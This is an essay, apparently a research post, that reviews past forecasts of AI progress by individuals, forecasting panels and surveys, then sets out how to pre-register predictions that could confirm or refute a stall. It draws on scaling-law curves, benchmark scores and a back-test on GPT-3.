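In 2023, Jessica Taylor made a prediction about the models of 2025 that allowed for the chance that test questions would leak. Her prompt asked for a sequence of 20 words in which two words appear twice in a row and two others appear three times in a row. A person can write "red red blue blue one one one two two two" and add ten different words. Taylor thought a model might solve this exact prompt, but that "probably something nearby that's easy for humans" would remain unsolved. In *2025 in AI predictions*,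 she marked her prediction "False" and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. She could have defended it, because "something nearby" covers many prompts and a determined critic could probably have found one that models still failed, so the verdict depended on her judging her own prediction fairly.

### Predictions in words about GPT-4

In late 2022, a few months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus made seven predictions in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. GPT-4 would make "a significant number of shake-your-head stupid errors", reason unreliably and often invent facts. Other programs would not be able to rely on its output. It would not be a general intelligence, and its alignment with human values would remain unsolved. Finally, large language models would be only part of the route to AGI, and within a decade the field would shift from pure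 scaling to combining them with other techniques.

GPT-4 did make silly errors and invent facts, so several of these predictions were right as written. But Marcus gave no probabilities or error rates, so a model that made a tenth as many mistakes could also have matched his predictions. He even allowed that GPT-4 might solve many of the individual items in earlier tests. His predictions for GPT-5, in *What to expect when you're expecting*, repeated much of the list almost word for word. Predictions that fit two such different models can't show whether progress stalled between them.

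The last of the seven is easier to assess. Developers have moved from pure scaling towards reinforcement learning and tools, well within the decade Marcus allowed, but they have mostly not built in the explicit knowledge he thought necessary.

After GPT-4's release, Marcus complained that OpenAI had not revealed what was in the training data, so nobody could explain the model's successes or predict its failures. His complaint is fair for any test with public questions. Alexander's method of trying similar prompts can catch a memorised answer, but it can't show how many questions of that kind the model was trained on.

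nostalgebraist refused to make numerical predictions at all. In *gpt-4 prediction*, also from before the release, the blogger considers predicting that GPT-4 would not understand Morse code, then drops the idea. Models would learn Morse code at some scale, and nothing important would follow from whether GPT-4 had reached it. The post predicts instead that GPT-4 "won't be very useful, and won't see much practical use" for at least a year, beyond the kinds of work businesses already did with GPT-3.

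Nostalgebraist tested this prediction against a rival forecast, OpenAI's expectation that its revenue would grow dramatically in 2023 and especially in 2024, and wrote that exactly one of the two would come true. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) was about $5.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, so the prediction failed by nostalgebraist's own test. Revenue does not show whether businesses used GPT-4 for new kinds of work, which was the other half of the claim.

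Forum users made more specific predictions, though these were not always easier to check. In the thread *What's the least impressive thing GPT-4 won't be able to do*, one user was about 90% confident that GPT-4 would play a newly invented board game worse than an average person who had just learned it in the same way. Testing this would require someone to invent a game and teach it to both GPT-4 and people. In *What will GPT-4 be incapable of*, another user expected GPT-4 to fail at multiplying four- or five-digit numbers. A reader asked how anyone would know they had used "the right prompt". Better prompts had already revealed hidden abilities in GPT-3, so a failure with one prompt would not have proved the prediction right.

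### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with much clearer terms. His opponent was Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
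2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not an expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-level screenplays.
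9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discoveries.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The last four tasks are meant to be at the limit of human ability. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task as done even if nobody has attempted it, provided AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage later tightened some of the wording. For the tenth task, a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields, and the papers may rely only on mathematics that is already, or almost, covered by existing libraries of checked proofs.

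If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to charity, and if Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000. Someone who cared only about the money would take Brundage's side only if they thought the chance of winning was above 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). We can infer almost nothing about Marcus's confidence from these odds, because he would come out ahead on average with any chance above 9%. They are only a rough guide to Brundage's confidence too, because both men promised to donate their share whatever happens, and the winner only chooses the charity.

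In January 2025, early forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, on the page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged this correct, though she thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The 2026 forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks.

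That count now looks too low, although only the judges can settle it. There is a strong case that mathematical results from autumn 2026 complete the ninth task. The judges would have to decide whether a proof of an old conjecture counts as paradigm-shifting and how much human help is allowed.

Marcus could win the bet even if AI had not stalled. He wins if AI fails at any three tasks, which could happen if AI did everything on the list except write great books, great screenplays and flawless code. A win for Brundage would be much more informative, because it would rule out a stall below human level on most of the list.

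### Forecasts fitted to smaller models

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's private code shortly after it began training the model. According to its GPT-4 report, researchers fitted a curve to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast a score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer marks by running each answer. The negative log of the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. Suppose a small model passes 10% of the time and one with ten times the compute passes 20%. The negative logs are 2.30 and 1.61, so the second value is 0.7 times the first. If each further tenfold increase in compute has the same effect, the pass rate rises to 32%, then 45%, then 58%. A developer could therefore forecast the 58% from models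 with at most a thousandth of the compute, which is about how far OpenAI extrapolated.

The coding forecast was accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where a plateau would have been most likely to show. It also published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders cannot verify that the forecast came first.

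*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extends the method with a formula that allows for a plateau:

−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ ÷ C^α

C is compute, and the other three terms are fitted constants. As compute grows, the pass rate approaches 100% if E₀ is zero, but levels off at 80% if E₀ is 0.22. Forecasters can also choose how many attempts the model gets at each problem, which affects how predictable the results are. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will almost always fail on a single try, but it has a 63% chance of solving the problem if given a thousand tries, so allowing more tries makes progress visible much earlier.

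Outsiders can make similar forecasts with public data. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post from February 2023, used scaling laws to forecast that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT* explains that the forecast assumed about a quarter of the compute GPT-4 used, and calls the forecast fairly accurate, with a relative error of 8.1%. A reader disagreed because the forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the 13.6% it got wrong. A forecast with a range, such as 70% to 85%, would have been easier to judge.

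In a stricter test, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024) collected the scores of 77 open models on standard tests and reduced each model's scores to three numbers. These accounted for about 97% of the differences between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for almost 80%. For each harder task, they fitted an S-curve to the weaker models' scores and used it to predict the stronger models' scores.

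"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" was published in May 2024 with fitted formulas and a commitment to test them on new models four months later. By 1 September there were 20 new models to test, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which was far larger than the models used for fitting. The formulas accurately predicted the new models' scores on four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. This is good evidence that scores can rise predictably in stronger models even when they are flat among weak ones.

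The method can't predict a general stall, though. Ruan and colleagues need a new model's scores on the standard tests before they can predict its score on another task, so their formulas could still be right even if all models stopped improving. The formulas are better suited to finding a plateau on a single task, where scores would fall further and further below the predicted curve.

### Steinhardt's panels, 2021 to 2023

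In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest in which a panel of professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests. They used a site called Hypermind, which paid them for accuracy. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The panel forecast 12.7% for 30 June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, about what the panel had expected for 2025. On MMLU, the panel forecast 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the panel's probability distributions.

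The error came partly from Hypermind's software, which limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but almost certainly not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of 2026 MATH scores from a group with a good record and no such limit. The June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

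The direction of the panel's miss on MATH depended on a single day. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the date the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the panel's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

However, the panel somewhat overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

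In July 2022, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The public forecasts on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's panel did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside its range.

He also wrote down his reasons, so he could later check whether they were correct. He had named most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. His accurate forecasts covered only two questions, and he made them just after Minerva had shown how fast scores could rise.

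People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a result counts, as a dispute over a rule about tools showed. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run programs scored 84.3% on MATH. Steinhardt's rules did not allow calculators, because a program can solve some competition problems by trying every possible answer. But this rule appeared only in a comment on one Metaculus question, and a reader found nothing in the main text of another that excluded the result.

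### The survey for 2025

In December 2024, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* invited people to record their expectations for 2025, citing the debate over recent reports that scaling had hit a wall as one reason. The 421 participants were mostly fairly junior people in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

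| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
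| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Scores rose a lot on all five tests, which counts against a stall in 2025. But the forecasts were less impressive than they look in the table, because OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, had entered her forecasts about a week before FrontierMath's best score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before the o3 announcement and 275 after it. Most forecasters therefore had to predict a rise on FrontierMath from 24% to about 40%, which is much easier than predicting one from 2%.

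Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified partly because they thought scores would keep climbing until they hit the ceiling. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that they didn't, because only an estimated 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it tested. Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, where some had ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

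The survey did little to settle the bigger disagreement about how soon AI will match people, because forecasters who expected this by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can expect the same test scores next year but differ on what those scores would mean.

### Forecasts for 2026

The successor to this survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions resolve on 31 December. One is about how fast METR's time horizons double. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a prediction market on the same question, traders at one point gave only a 5% chance of a doubling time longer than seven months, which was roughly the doubling time from 2019 to 2025. If METR changes its tasks, the new version counts only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. METR changed them in November, so the organisers may have to decide whether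 the new version qualifies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of time horizons at the harder standard of 80% success. The survey began on 20 April 2026, when the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record across many subjects) expected 3.5. As with o3, a major result arrived during the survey, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May.

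Cotra, who now works at METR, made the most detailed individual forecasts for 2026. On 14 January she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and about 40 hours. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for the previous best model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours by December. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also describes progress in coding as faster than its forecasters had expected.

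Her forecast for Epoch AI's capabilities index looks much better than her time-horizon forecast, which was far too cautious. She predicted that the best score would be 169 by the end of the year. It was 162 in June, and would reach about 170 by year-end at the pace she had assumed, 15.5 points a year. The exact error in her time-horizon forecast may never be known, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

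Cotra also chose ten tasks in five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
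| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |

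She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. The number of tasks completed is weaker evidence. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. It would also have about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of completing all five easier tasks, assuming each has an 80% chance and the tasks are independent, so even that result would not be strong evidence that she had underestimated progress.

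Cotra's doubtful cases come from the wording of her predictions. AI agents had proved new theorems, but readers pointed out that she had predicted a publishable paper, and they doubted that an agent could explain its own work well enough. She asked two AI models about the birthday party and got different answers. One answer was that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone reporting it, and the other was that this probably had not happened yet. She leaned towards the second answer but left the result as unclear, partly because nobody may want to pay for the setup such a party would need.

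### Too little progress and too much

The panels' worst errors on capability tests were mostly underestimates, but individuals who make bold public predictions often overestimate progress. Taylor's collection has many examples. One person gave a 60% chance that in 2025 a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Another predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of that year, but the best score was 37.2%. A third expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

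Taylor warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable predictions about the next year or two, so her collection can't show what AI researchers as a whole believed. Some of the predictions were wrong mainly about the date. One was that an o-series model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, came eleven months after the deadline.

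Forecasters underestimated progress most on tests where the best score was low and few people had tried to raise it. The best score on MATH was 7% before Minerva, and the best on FrontierMath was 2% before o3. One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that forecasters should look at how much scores on other tests had changed in the year after those tests were published. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A 2021 forecaster who knew this might have given a jump like Minerva's a real chance.

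The 2025 survey only partly fits the idea that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical effects. Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI but predicted only about half the actual revenue. Cotra made both errors and also overestimated most of the test scores.

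## How to write a prediction that could confirm or refute a stall

Many past forecasts settled little because their wording fitted several outcomes, or because nobody had agreed which tools and tests would count. Pre-registering a prediction deals with both problems if the forecaster also publishes the rules for judging it. The aim is to write rules that people would accept as fair whether or not they expect a stall.

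### A claim and its rival

A prediction tests a theory only if people with a different theory expect something else. Suppose Vera expects a stall and gives an 80% chance that the best score on a set of legal tasks will rise by less than five points in a year, while Tom expects progress and gives the same outcome a 10% chance. Under Christiano's scoring method, a rise of less than five points would favour Vera's theory by 8 to 1, and a larger one would favour Tom's by 4.5 to 1. If both had said 50%, neither result would favour either theory.

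Vera also has to say what she expects to stop improving. She needs to register separate predictions for a loss plateau, a flat score on one task and a stall across most tasks, since any one can happen without the others.

### One model family or the best models

Testing a claim that greater size will stop helping requires a family of models that differ only in size, like the eight in the GPT-3 paper. Outsiders rarely have access to such a family. Ruan and colleagues note that developers of open models usually train only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions.

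A test of a claim about the frontier follows the best models by date, whatever methods their developers used, so compute is a poor horizontal axis. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's loss data, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, and many took far fewer. A plot of these models against compute would show rapid progress at nearly constant scale, which provides little evidence about whether more scale would help.

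A frontier claim must also name the companies whose models count. A forecaster who had followed only Anthropic would have missed the speed-up of 2024, which nostalgebraist traces to OpenAI. Forecasters usually use the best model from any company, but a registered prediction can also list several companies and count a stall only if most of them slow down.

### A panel of tasks with room to improve

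A stall affects most tasks at once, so a prediction should cover more than one test. It might cover twelve tasks on which the best model now scores between 20% and 60% of the usable range, which runs from chance to the highest score the answer key allows. Such tasks are getting harder to find, as Kinniment and colleagues warn.

The panel should include some tasks that would improve even if the stall theory were right. Ruthenis, for example, predicts that reinforcement learning will help mainly where answers are easy to check. Suppose the panel has four tasks with checkable answers and eight open-ended ones. If only the four improve, that supports Ruthenis's theory. If all twelve improve, that counts against it. If none improve, either the stall is wider than Ruthenis predicted or the panel is faulty. Testing older models on the panel beforehand helps rule out a fault. If it can't distinguish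 the best model of 2025 from the best of 2026, it couldn't detect another year of progress either.

The fewer questions a test has, the harder it is to detect a small change in score. On 100 questions, chance alone moves a score of 50% by about five points in either direction, so classifying any change under five points as flat would mostly measure luck. On 1,000 questions, chance moves the score by about 1.6 points.

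Each task needs a graded measure as well as a pass-or-fail score, because all-or-nothing scoring can hide progress. The graded measure could be the share of steps completed, the probability given to the right answer, or the number of successes in 100 attempts. The forecaster must also set a rule for cases where the two measures disagree. One sensible rule is to count a task as flat only if both measures are flat, and as undecided if only the graded measure rises.

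A prediction about time horizons is better stated as a doubling time than as a number of hours. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raised the estimated horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed the doubling time.

The questions should be private. To prove that they haven't changed, the forecaster can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file, a short code that anyone can recompute once the file is released. But a company can record the questions when someone tests its model on them, so it is safer to use half for the starting score and keep the other half for the end. Before doing this, the forecaster should check on an older model that the halves are equally hard.

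### Prompts, tools and cost

In their work on forecasting AI agents' scores, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) showed how much elicitation matters. With a simple set-up of two command shells and a file editor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best public set-up known to use the same model solved 62.2%. A tester who switched from the first set-up to the second during the year would record a 29-point rise even though the model hadn't changed.

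They therefore made two forecasts, one for their own set-up, capped at 50 messages and 2 million tokens per attempt, and one for the best scores anyone had published. A registered prediction of a stall can include both. Results from the fixed set-up show whether the models have improved, while the best published scores show what people can get out of them. However, a cap that suited the old models may be too tight for new ones that work for longer. A limit in dollars per task is fairer, and the forecaster should say whether that limit will stay the same as prices fall.

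Pimpale and colleagues also published a forecast that the best set-ups would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on the hacking test Cybench in January 2026. At the end of 2025, the best scores were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench. The same method produced one forecast that was too high and another that was too low, so a score below trend on a single test is weak evidence of a stall.

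### How gains from post-training count

Post-training gains count in a test of whether the frontier has stalled, but not in a test of whether pretraining has. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's test data, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Tests of these models would therefore have correctly found a plateau in loss but steady progress on the index.

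The best approach is to register both measures, with a separate threshold for each. For open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov's estimates give a rough guide. A gain of about 13 ECI points in a year would mean progress had continued. A gain of about 7 would be expected if pretraining had stopped but post-training had continued. A gain of 2 or 3 would suggest both had nearly stopped. The best models overall have improved faster than this, so a prediction about them needs higher thresholds.

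机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a developer facing a limit on pretraining loss could move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage. The registration should therefore define the base model as the last version before any reinforcement learning and record whether the company moved any next-token training to a later stage.

### What voids the test

Some events make a result uninformative. The forecaster has to list them in advance, or the losing side will find one afterwards.

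A voluntary pause can slow progress without being evidence about what a larger model could do. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At the rate OpenAI's loss fell in 2026, a six-week delay would forgo a drop in loss of only about 0.018. A reasonable rule would extend the prediction's deadline by the length of the pause and void the test if the pause lasts more than three months. An agreement Pachocki has proposed would have a larger effect. Companies would set limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they could monitor AI well enough, so loss could level off at the agreed limit.

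A company may have a better model than any it has released. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on its version of ECI, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released. The registration can count only released models or include internal ones, but it must use the same rule at the start and the end. If it counts only released models, a flat result should not count as a stall when those models lag far behind internal ones.

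**A changed tokenizer or test set.** A new tokenizer can hide progress. At the loss of 0.732 that OpenAI's unreleased November model reached, splitting the same code into 5% fewer tokens would hide almost 0.04. Loss per character avoids this problem:

loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ number of characters

If the company publishes only loss per token, a new tokenizer invalidates the test unless the company also retests an old model with that tokenizer. A new set of test text also invalidates the test.

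A benchmark is saturated once its score passes 90% of the usable range. It then leaves the panel and counts as having improved. If more than a third of the benchmarks start above that level, the panel is too easy to test the prediction.

A model's loss can rise without the model becoming less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other model. More realistic changes, such as a different learning rate schedule at the end of training, can also raise the loss without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company that wanted its models to look weaker could raise the loss without giving up much revenue.

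If a prediction depends on private figures that the judge can't see, its registration should at least require that the judge be able to publish the main conclusions and describe what was missing. METR could do both for the October assessment, despite Anthropic's heavy redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and such an evaluator could confirm a single number without publishing the rest.

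Most of these events can make progress look slower but not faster, so they should void only a flat result. If loss falls a long way despite a pause, that should still count against a stall.

### Comparing a curve that continues with one that levels off

Besides setting a threshold, a forecaster can fit two curves to the results of existing models, one that keeps improving and one that levels off. The forecaster can then check which curve better predicts the results of new models.

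Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, give a formula that covers both cases. With one bend, or "break", it is:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x ÷ d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here *y* is an error or loss, and *x* is the quantity that grows, such as compute. The constant *a* is the limit that *y* approaches if improvement continues indefinitely, and *b* sets the overall height. Before the break, *c₀* sets how fast the error falls. The break comes at *x* = *d*, *f* sets how gradual it is, and *c₁* is the change in slope. Far beyond the break, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁). If *c₁* is zero, there is no break and the curve continues as before. If *c₁* equals −c₀, the exponent becomes zero and the curve goes flat.

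Suppose the error halves with each tenfold increase in compute, from 40% to 20% to 10%. Over the next two increases, it would fall to 5% and then 2.5% if the trend continued, or stay at 10% if the curve levelled off abruptly at the third model. Both curves fit the first three models equally well, so nobody could choose between them until larger models were trained.

Caballero and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to results from smaller models or datasets and predicting results for larger ones. It gave the best predictions on 75% of the language tasks, while none of the four older formulas was best on more than 10%. This is partly because three of the older formulas can't describe a curve that starts flat and then falls steeply, and none of the four can describe one that reverses direction. But the fitted points in these tests usually included some near the break. No formula can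 predict a break so far beyond the largest existing model that it has no effect on the available data.

The formula's flexibility is also a drawback. It has six constants with one break and nine with two, and Caballero and colleagues note that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve. A commenter on the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raised the same objection to checking whether a bent line fits better than a straight one.

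New data can resolve that objection. METR suggested early on that time horizons had begun to grow faster in 2024, but it had only six data points, and *METR Time Horizons* describes the idea as speculative at the time. Data from later models confirmed the faster growth.

Before new models exist, a forecaster can test a method on old ones. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date and split them into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

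| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Release date → general ability → test score | 8.2 |
| Release date → users' ratings → test score | 9.5 |
| Compute → general ability → test score | 10.5 |
| Compute → test score | 11.9 |
| Release date → test score | 12.5 |
| Compute → users' ratings → test score | 19.7 |

General ability here is a single number that summarises a model's scores on many tests. Forecasting that number first, and then each test score from it, worked better than forecasting the test scores directly. An earlier paper by Owen (2024) extrapolated scores directly from compute, using models from different developers. Ruan and colleagues point out that developers get different amounts of ability from the same compute, which limits that approach. Even the best method in the table is off by about eight points, so a registered prediction shouldn't count a five-point shortfall on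 one test as a stall.

A fitted curve also needs a range around it, because without one nobody can tell whether a miss of ten points is surprising. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most existing methods give only a single best estimate.

It takes several new models to choose between two curves. If the curves were equally good and each new model were an independent test, a given curve would come closer on a single new model half the time. It would come closer on all of five new models only 3% of the time (1 in 32). Two versions of the same model aren't independent tests, and dprkay suspects that two of the unnamed models in METR's chart of Anthropic's progress were early or alternative versions of public ones.

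### A back-test on GPT-3

The GPT-3 series shows how this would have worked in 2020. The exercise takes the few-shot scores of the seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and predicts the score of the largest. Both curves are S-curves:

score = chance + (top − chance) ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ N)))

*N* is the number of parameters. The top is 100% in the continuing curve, but in the levelling curve it is a third constant, fitted along with *a* and *b*. The best constants minimize the sum of the squared errors, with each error measured in percentage points.

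| Task | Shape up to 13 billion parameters | Continuing curve predicts | Levelling curve predicts | GPT-3 scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Smooth rise | 86% | 64% | 71.2% |
| Three-digit addition | Near zero, then 8.4% | Over 99% | Anything from 8% to over 99% | 80.4% |
| WiC | Flat | 52% | 52% | 55.3% |

On TriviaQA, the levelling curve fits the seven models better, with a typical error of 0.7 points compared with 2.4 for the other curve, and it comes closer to GPT-3's score. But its fitted ceiling is 65%, and GPT-3 scored six points above that. The levelling side would therefore have won if the rule was that the closer curve wins, but not if the rule was that no model would pass the predicted ceiling.

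The prediction for addition depends heavily on one model, and almost as heavily on the fitting method. The continuing curve predicts a score of over 99% when fitted to all seven models, but only about 3% without the 13-billion-parameter model. Another standard way to fit an S-curve, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, predicts 16% from all seven models. A forecaster could have published any of these numbers in good faith. The levelling curve doesn't help, because any maximum score above about 8% fits the data equally well.

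On WiC the two curves give the same prediction, so the result doesn't support one over the other. GPT-3's extra three points disappeared on the benchmark's own test server, so they are not clear evidence of progress. A curve that stays flat up to 13 billion parameters and rises at some later point would also have fitted all seven scores, and PaLM's later improvement on this task had that shape.

Results from eight models are enough to forecast performance, within a wide range, on a task where scores have improved smoothly with model size, but not to tell whether flat scores will stay flat. A prediction registered in 2020 would have needed at least two or three more models beyond GPT-3, each several times larger than the last, and the same curve-fitting method throughout.

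### A one-year registration on loss

The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's private code offers a simpler test, because measuring it requires no prompts, tools or answer key. The starting value is 0.732, the loss of the unreleased model of November 2026. The final value is the lowest loss, on the same code and with the same tokenizer, of any OpenAI base model that has finished pretraining by 30 November 2027, whether or not it has been released.

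| Fall in one year | Final loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.05 | Above 0.682 | Counts for a stall in pretraining |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.632 to 0.682 | Undecided |
| More than 0.10 | Below 0.632 | Counts against it |

The thresholds come from the two trends that Cotra and Denain fitted, in which loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A return to the old rate would count as a stall in pretraining, and another year at the new rate would count clearly against one. The new rate is uncertain, though. Techkoll reports a range whose low end is four times the old rate. At that rate, loss would fall by 0.088 in a year, and the result would be inconclusive.

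The starting point has to be the unreleased model. The best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761. A forecast that started there and ended with an unreleased model would count a fall of 0.029 that had already happened, which is more than half of the first threshold.

Before the result is known, the forecaster gives a probability for a stall and for each outcome. Suppose the forecaster thinks a stall is 20% likely. If there is one, the chance of a fall below 0.05 is 80%, since the stall might begin too late in the year to show. If there isn't one, the chance of such a flat result is 10%, since OpenAI might have technical trouble. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a stall after a flat result:

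(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 67%

For the other outcomes, the forecaster also has to divide up the remaining probability. The table uses one plausible choice.

| Result | Chance if there is a stall | Chance if there isn't | Overall chance | Probability of a stall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (less than 0.05) | 80% | 10% | 24% | 67% |
| Undecided | 15% | 20% | 19% | 16% |
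| Large fall (more than 0.10) | 5% | 70% | 57% | 2% |

Someone who knew only that the result wasn't flat would put the probability of a stall at 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 5%. The probabilities in the last column, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the original 20%, so a forecaster can't expect every possible result to make them more confident.

The 10% is the most doubtful number. If gw is right about why OpenAI's loss was flat for so long, flat years can be common even when models haven't reached a limit, and 30% might be a better figure. A flat result would then raise the probability of a stall only to 0.16 ÷ 0.40, or 40%.

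Models could also become much more capable even if the result is flat. A fall of 0.04 would take OpenAI's best model to 0.692, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, but it would still count as a stall in pretraining under the registration. The registration therefore needs a companion test based on ECI or a panel of tasks.

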